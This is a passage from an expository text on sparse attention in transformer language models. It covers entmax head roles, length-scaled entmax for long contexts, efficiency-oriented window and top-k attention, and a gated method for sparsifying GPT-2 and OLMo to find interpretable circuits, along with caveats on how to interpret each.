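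Some of the sparse heads had recognisable roles. The model splits rare words into pieces, and one head with α = 1.91 grouped the pieces of the same word. Correia and colleagues scored heads from 0 to 1 on how well they did this. Two heads in the adaptive model scored 0.885 and 0.898, while no softmax head exceeded 0.8.

Other roles did not depend on sparsity. One head, with an α of only 1.05, put 99.5 per cent of the question word's attention on the question mark, but a softmax head already put 98.5 per cent there. Heads that attend to the previous token were also only slightly more concentrated in the adaptive model.

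We can know that a head gathers word pieces across many sentences without knowing why the model chose a particular translation. Correia and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that their analysis focuses on how heads behave "rather than on explanations for predictions".

### Entmax in long texts

More recent work on entmax aims instead to keep attention focused as texts grow longer. Suppose one token's score is 5 higher than all the others, which are equal. Softmax gives it a weight of 0.60 in a text of 100 tokens but only 0.015 in a text of 10,000. With 1.5-entmax, a lead of 2 is enough for the token to get all the weight, however many others there are.

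*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the scores stay within a fixed range, the entropy of the softmax weights approaches its maximum as the text grows, so attention spreads over nearly the whole text. Entmax can avoid this if the number of non-zero weights grows more slowly than the text, which depends on the scores.

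Entmax can also exclude too much. In a longer text, the highest and lowest scores tend to be further apart, and for independent, normally distributed scores the gap grows roughly as √(ln n). With a fixed α, attention may then become too concentrated for tasks where many tokens matter. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by

δ + β(ln n)^γ

where each head learns how to set β and γ for each token. A negative γ counteracts the widening gap. After training on texts of 64 tokens, their model reached 95.3 per cent accuracy on a recall task with 65,000 tokens. They also report better language modelling and retrieval on texts eight times as long as those in training.

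These results concern performance, and the methods behind them make zero weights harder to interpret in two ways. First, as with sparsegen, the number of non-zero weights depends on the scale of the scores, which now changes with the length of the text. Second, the model may use ALiBi, a position encoding that lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance from the query token. Entmax then gives zero weight to every token beyond some distance, so a token can get zero weight because it is too far away rather than because it is irrelevant.

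### Sparsity that saves computation

Much of what people call sparse attention in language models is designed to save computation rather than to explain a model's output. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Sparse attention designed for efficiency skips most of them. In some models, each token attends only to a window of neighbours, sometimes along with a few positions that every token attends to. In others, each token attends to the k tokens with the highest scores. Draye and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model from 2025, as an example of this top-k approach.

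Fixed-window attention puts zeros in the same positions for every text of the same length, so these zeros give no information about a particular prediction. Distant words can still affect the prediction, because information can move from window to window as it passes through the layers. In top-k attention, the positions of the zeros depend on the text, but their number is fixed in advance, and each layer makes its own selection.

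If a model is accurate with a window or a top-k rule, it can do without the comparisons it skips. To test whether the selected tokens explain the model's output, researchers would have to delete them from the input and compare the effect with that of deleting skipped tokens, as in comprehensiveness tests.

### Making a trained model sparse

Draye and colleagues wanted sparse attention that helps people understand an existing language model. Imposing a top-k rule on a finished model damages its performance, so they continued its training with a gate on every connection between two tokens. With q_i and k_j as the vectors that the head compares, the gate is open with probability

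P(G_ij = 1) = σ(q_i · k_j)

and the model multiplies each softmax weight by G_ij, which is either 0 or 1. If q_i · k_j is −5, the gate opens less than one per cent of the time. An approximation lets gradients pass through the random draw, so the model can learn which gates to open.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a target. It does this by alternating between two steps. One adjusts the model to reduce

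(expected open gates) + ω × (loss − target)

and the other raises ω when the loss is above the target and lowers it when the loss is below. The pressure towards sparsity therefore increases for as long as the model can afford it.

The weights that remain are not rescaled to sum to 1, so a head that finds no useful information can close all its gates. This probably explains why the attention sink mostly disappeared. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the beginning-of-text token dropped sharply after the first three layers and was close to zero from the sixth layer on. But softmax still computes the weights over all tokens, so a token behind a closed gate can change how much weight the others get.

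The method left GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, with 0.22 per cent of its connections, and OLMo, which has 7 billion, with 0.44 per cent. A GPT-2 head has 2,080 possible connections in a text of 64 tokens, since each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones, and 0.22 per cent of these is about five.

The paper describes this as "without sacrificing performance", which is nearly right. The targets allowed the loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 2 and 4 per cent respectively. OLMo's scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's. In a preliminary test with an 8,192-token context, sparse and dense versions of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, given the same extra training, both found facts hidden in long texts about 92 per cent of the time.

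### Circuits and highlighted words

Draye and colleagues use this sparsity to find circuits. A circuit is a set of model components, such as attention heads and the connections between tokens, that produces a particular behaviour. To find one, they compare two prompts that differ in one respect. One prompt is "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", which the model should continue with a number above 63. The other has 1301 in place of 1363.

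They replace each component's activity on the first prompt with its activity on the second and measure how much this weakens the model's preference for correct answers. They rank the components by this effect, then keep only the highest-ranked ones active and count how many are needed to preserve 90 per cent of the preference.

To copy a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads, while the sparse version needed 9. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. When the sparse model completed "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small", five heads carried 80 per cent of the influence from "large" to the answer, compared with more than forty in the original.

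A heatmap or rationale for "not good" shows which words mattered. A circuit could show that an early head moves information from "not" to "good" and that a later head moves the result to the output. It can therefore describe the mixing of information between words that makes attention heatmaps unreliable, though we would still need to know what the mixed information at "good" represents.

The circuit can also be tested, since the selected components must reproduce most of the behaviour on their own. This test resembles sufficiency for rationales and has similar weaknesses. Switching off the other components puts the model in a state it never encounters in ordinary use. Draye and colleagues tried setting the activity of these components to zero and to its average, and for each model they reported whichever method gave the smaller circuits.

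Which heads count as part of the circuit also depends on the second prompt. Both prompts about the demonstrations call for a year, so a head that only detects this would behave the same on both and get a low score, even though the model could not answer without it. The circuit therefore explains why the model produces some years rather than others, but not why it produces a year at all. Draye and colleagues write that sparse circuits can help identify the tokens and heads behind a prediction but "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour".

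A circuit in the sparse model does not explain the original model. On two tasks, only 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads were the same in the sparse and original versions of GPT-2. For individual connections, the overlap was 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, because they aimed to reorganise the computation rather than trim it. Someone who has to account for a model's decisions could therefore use these circuits only if the sparse version made those decisions.
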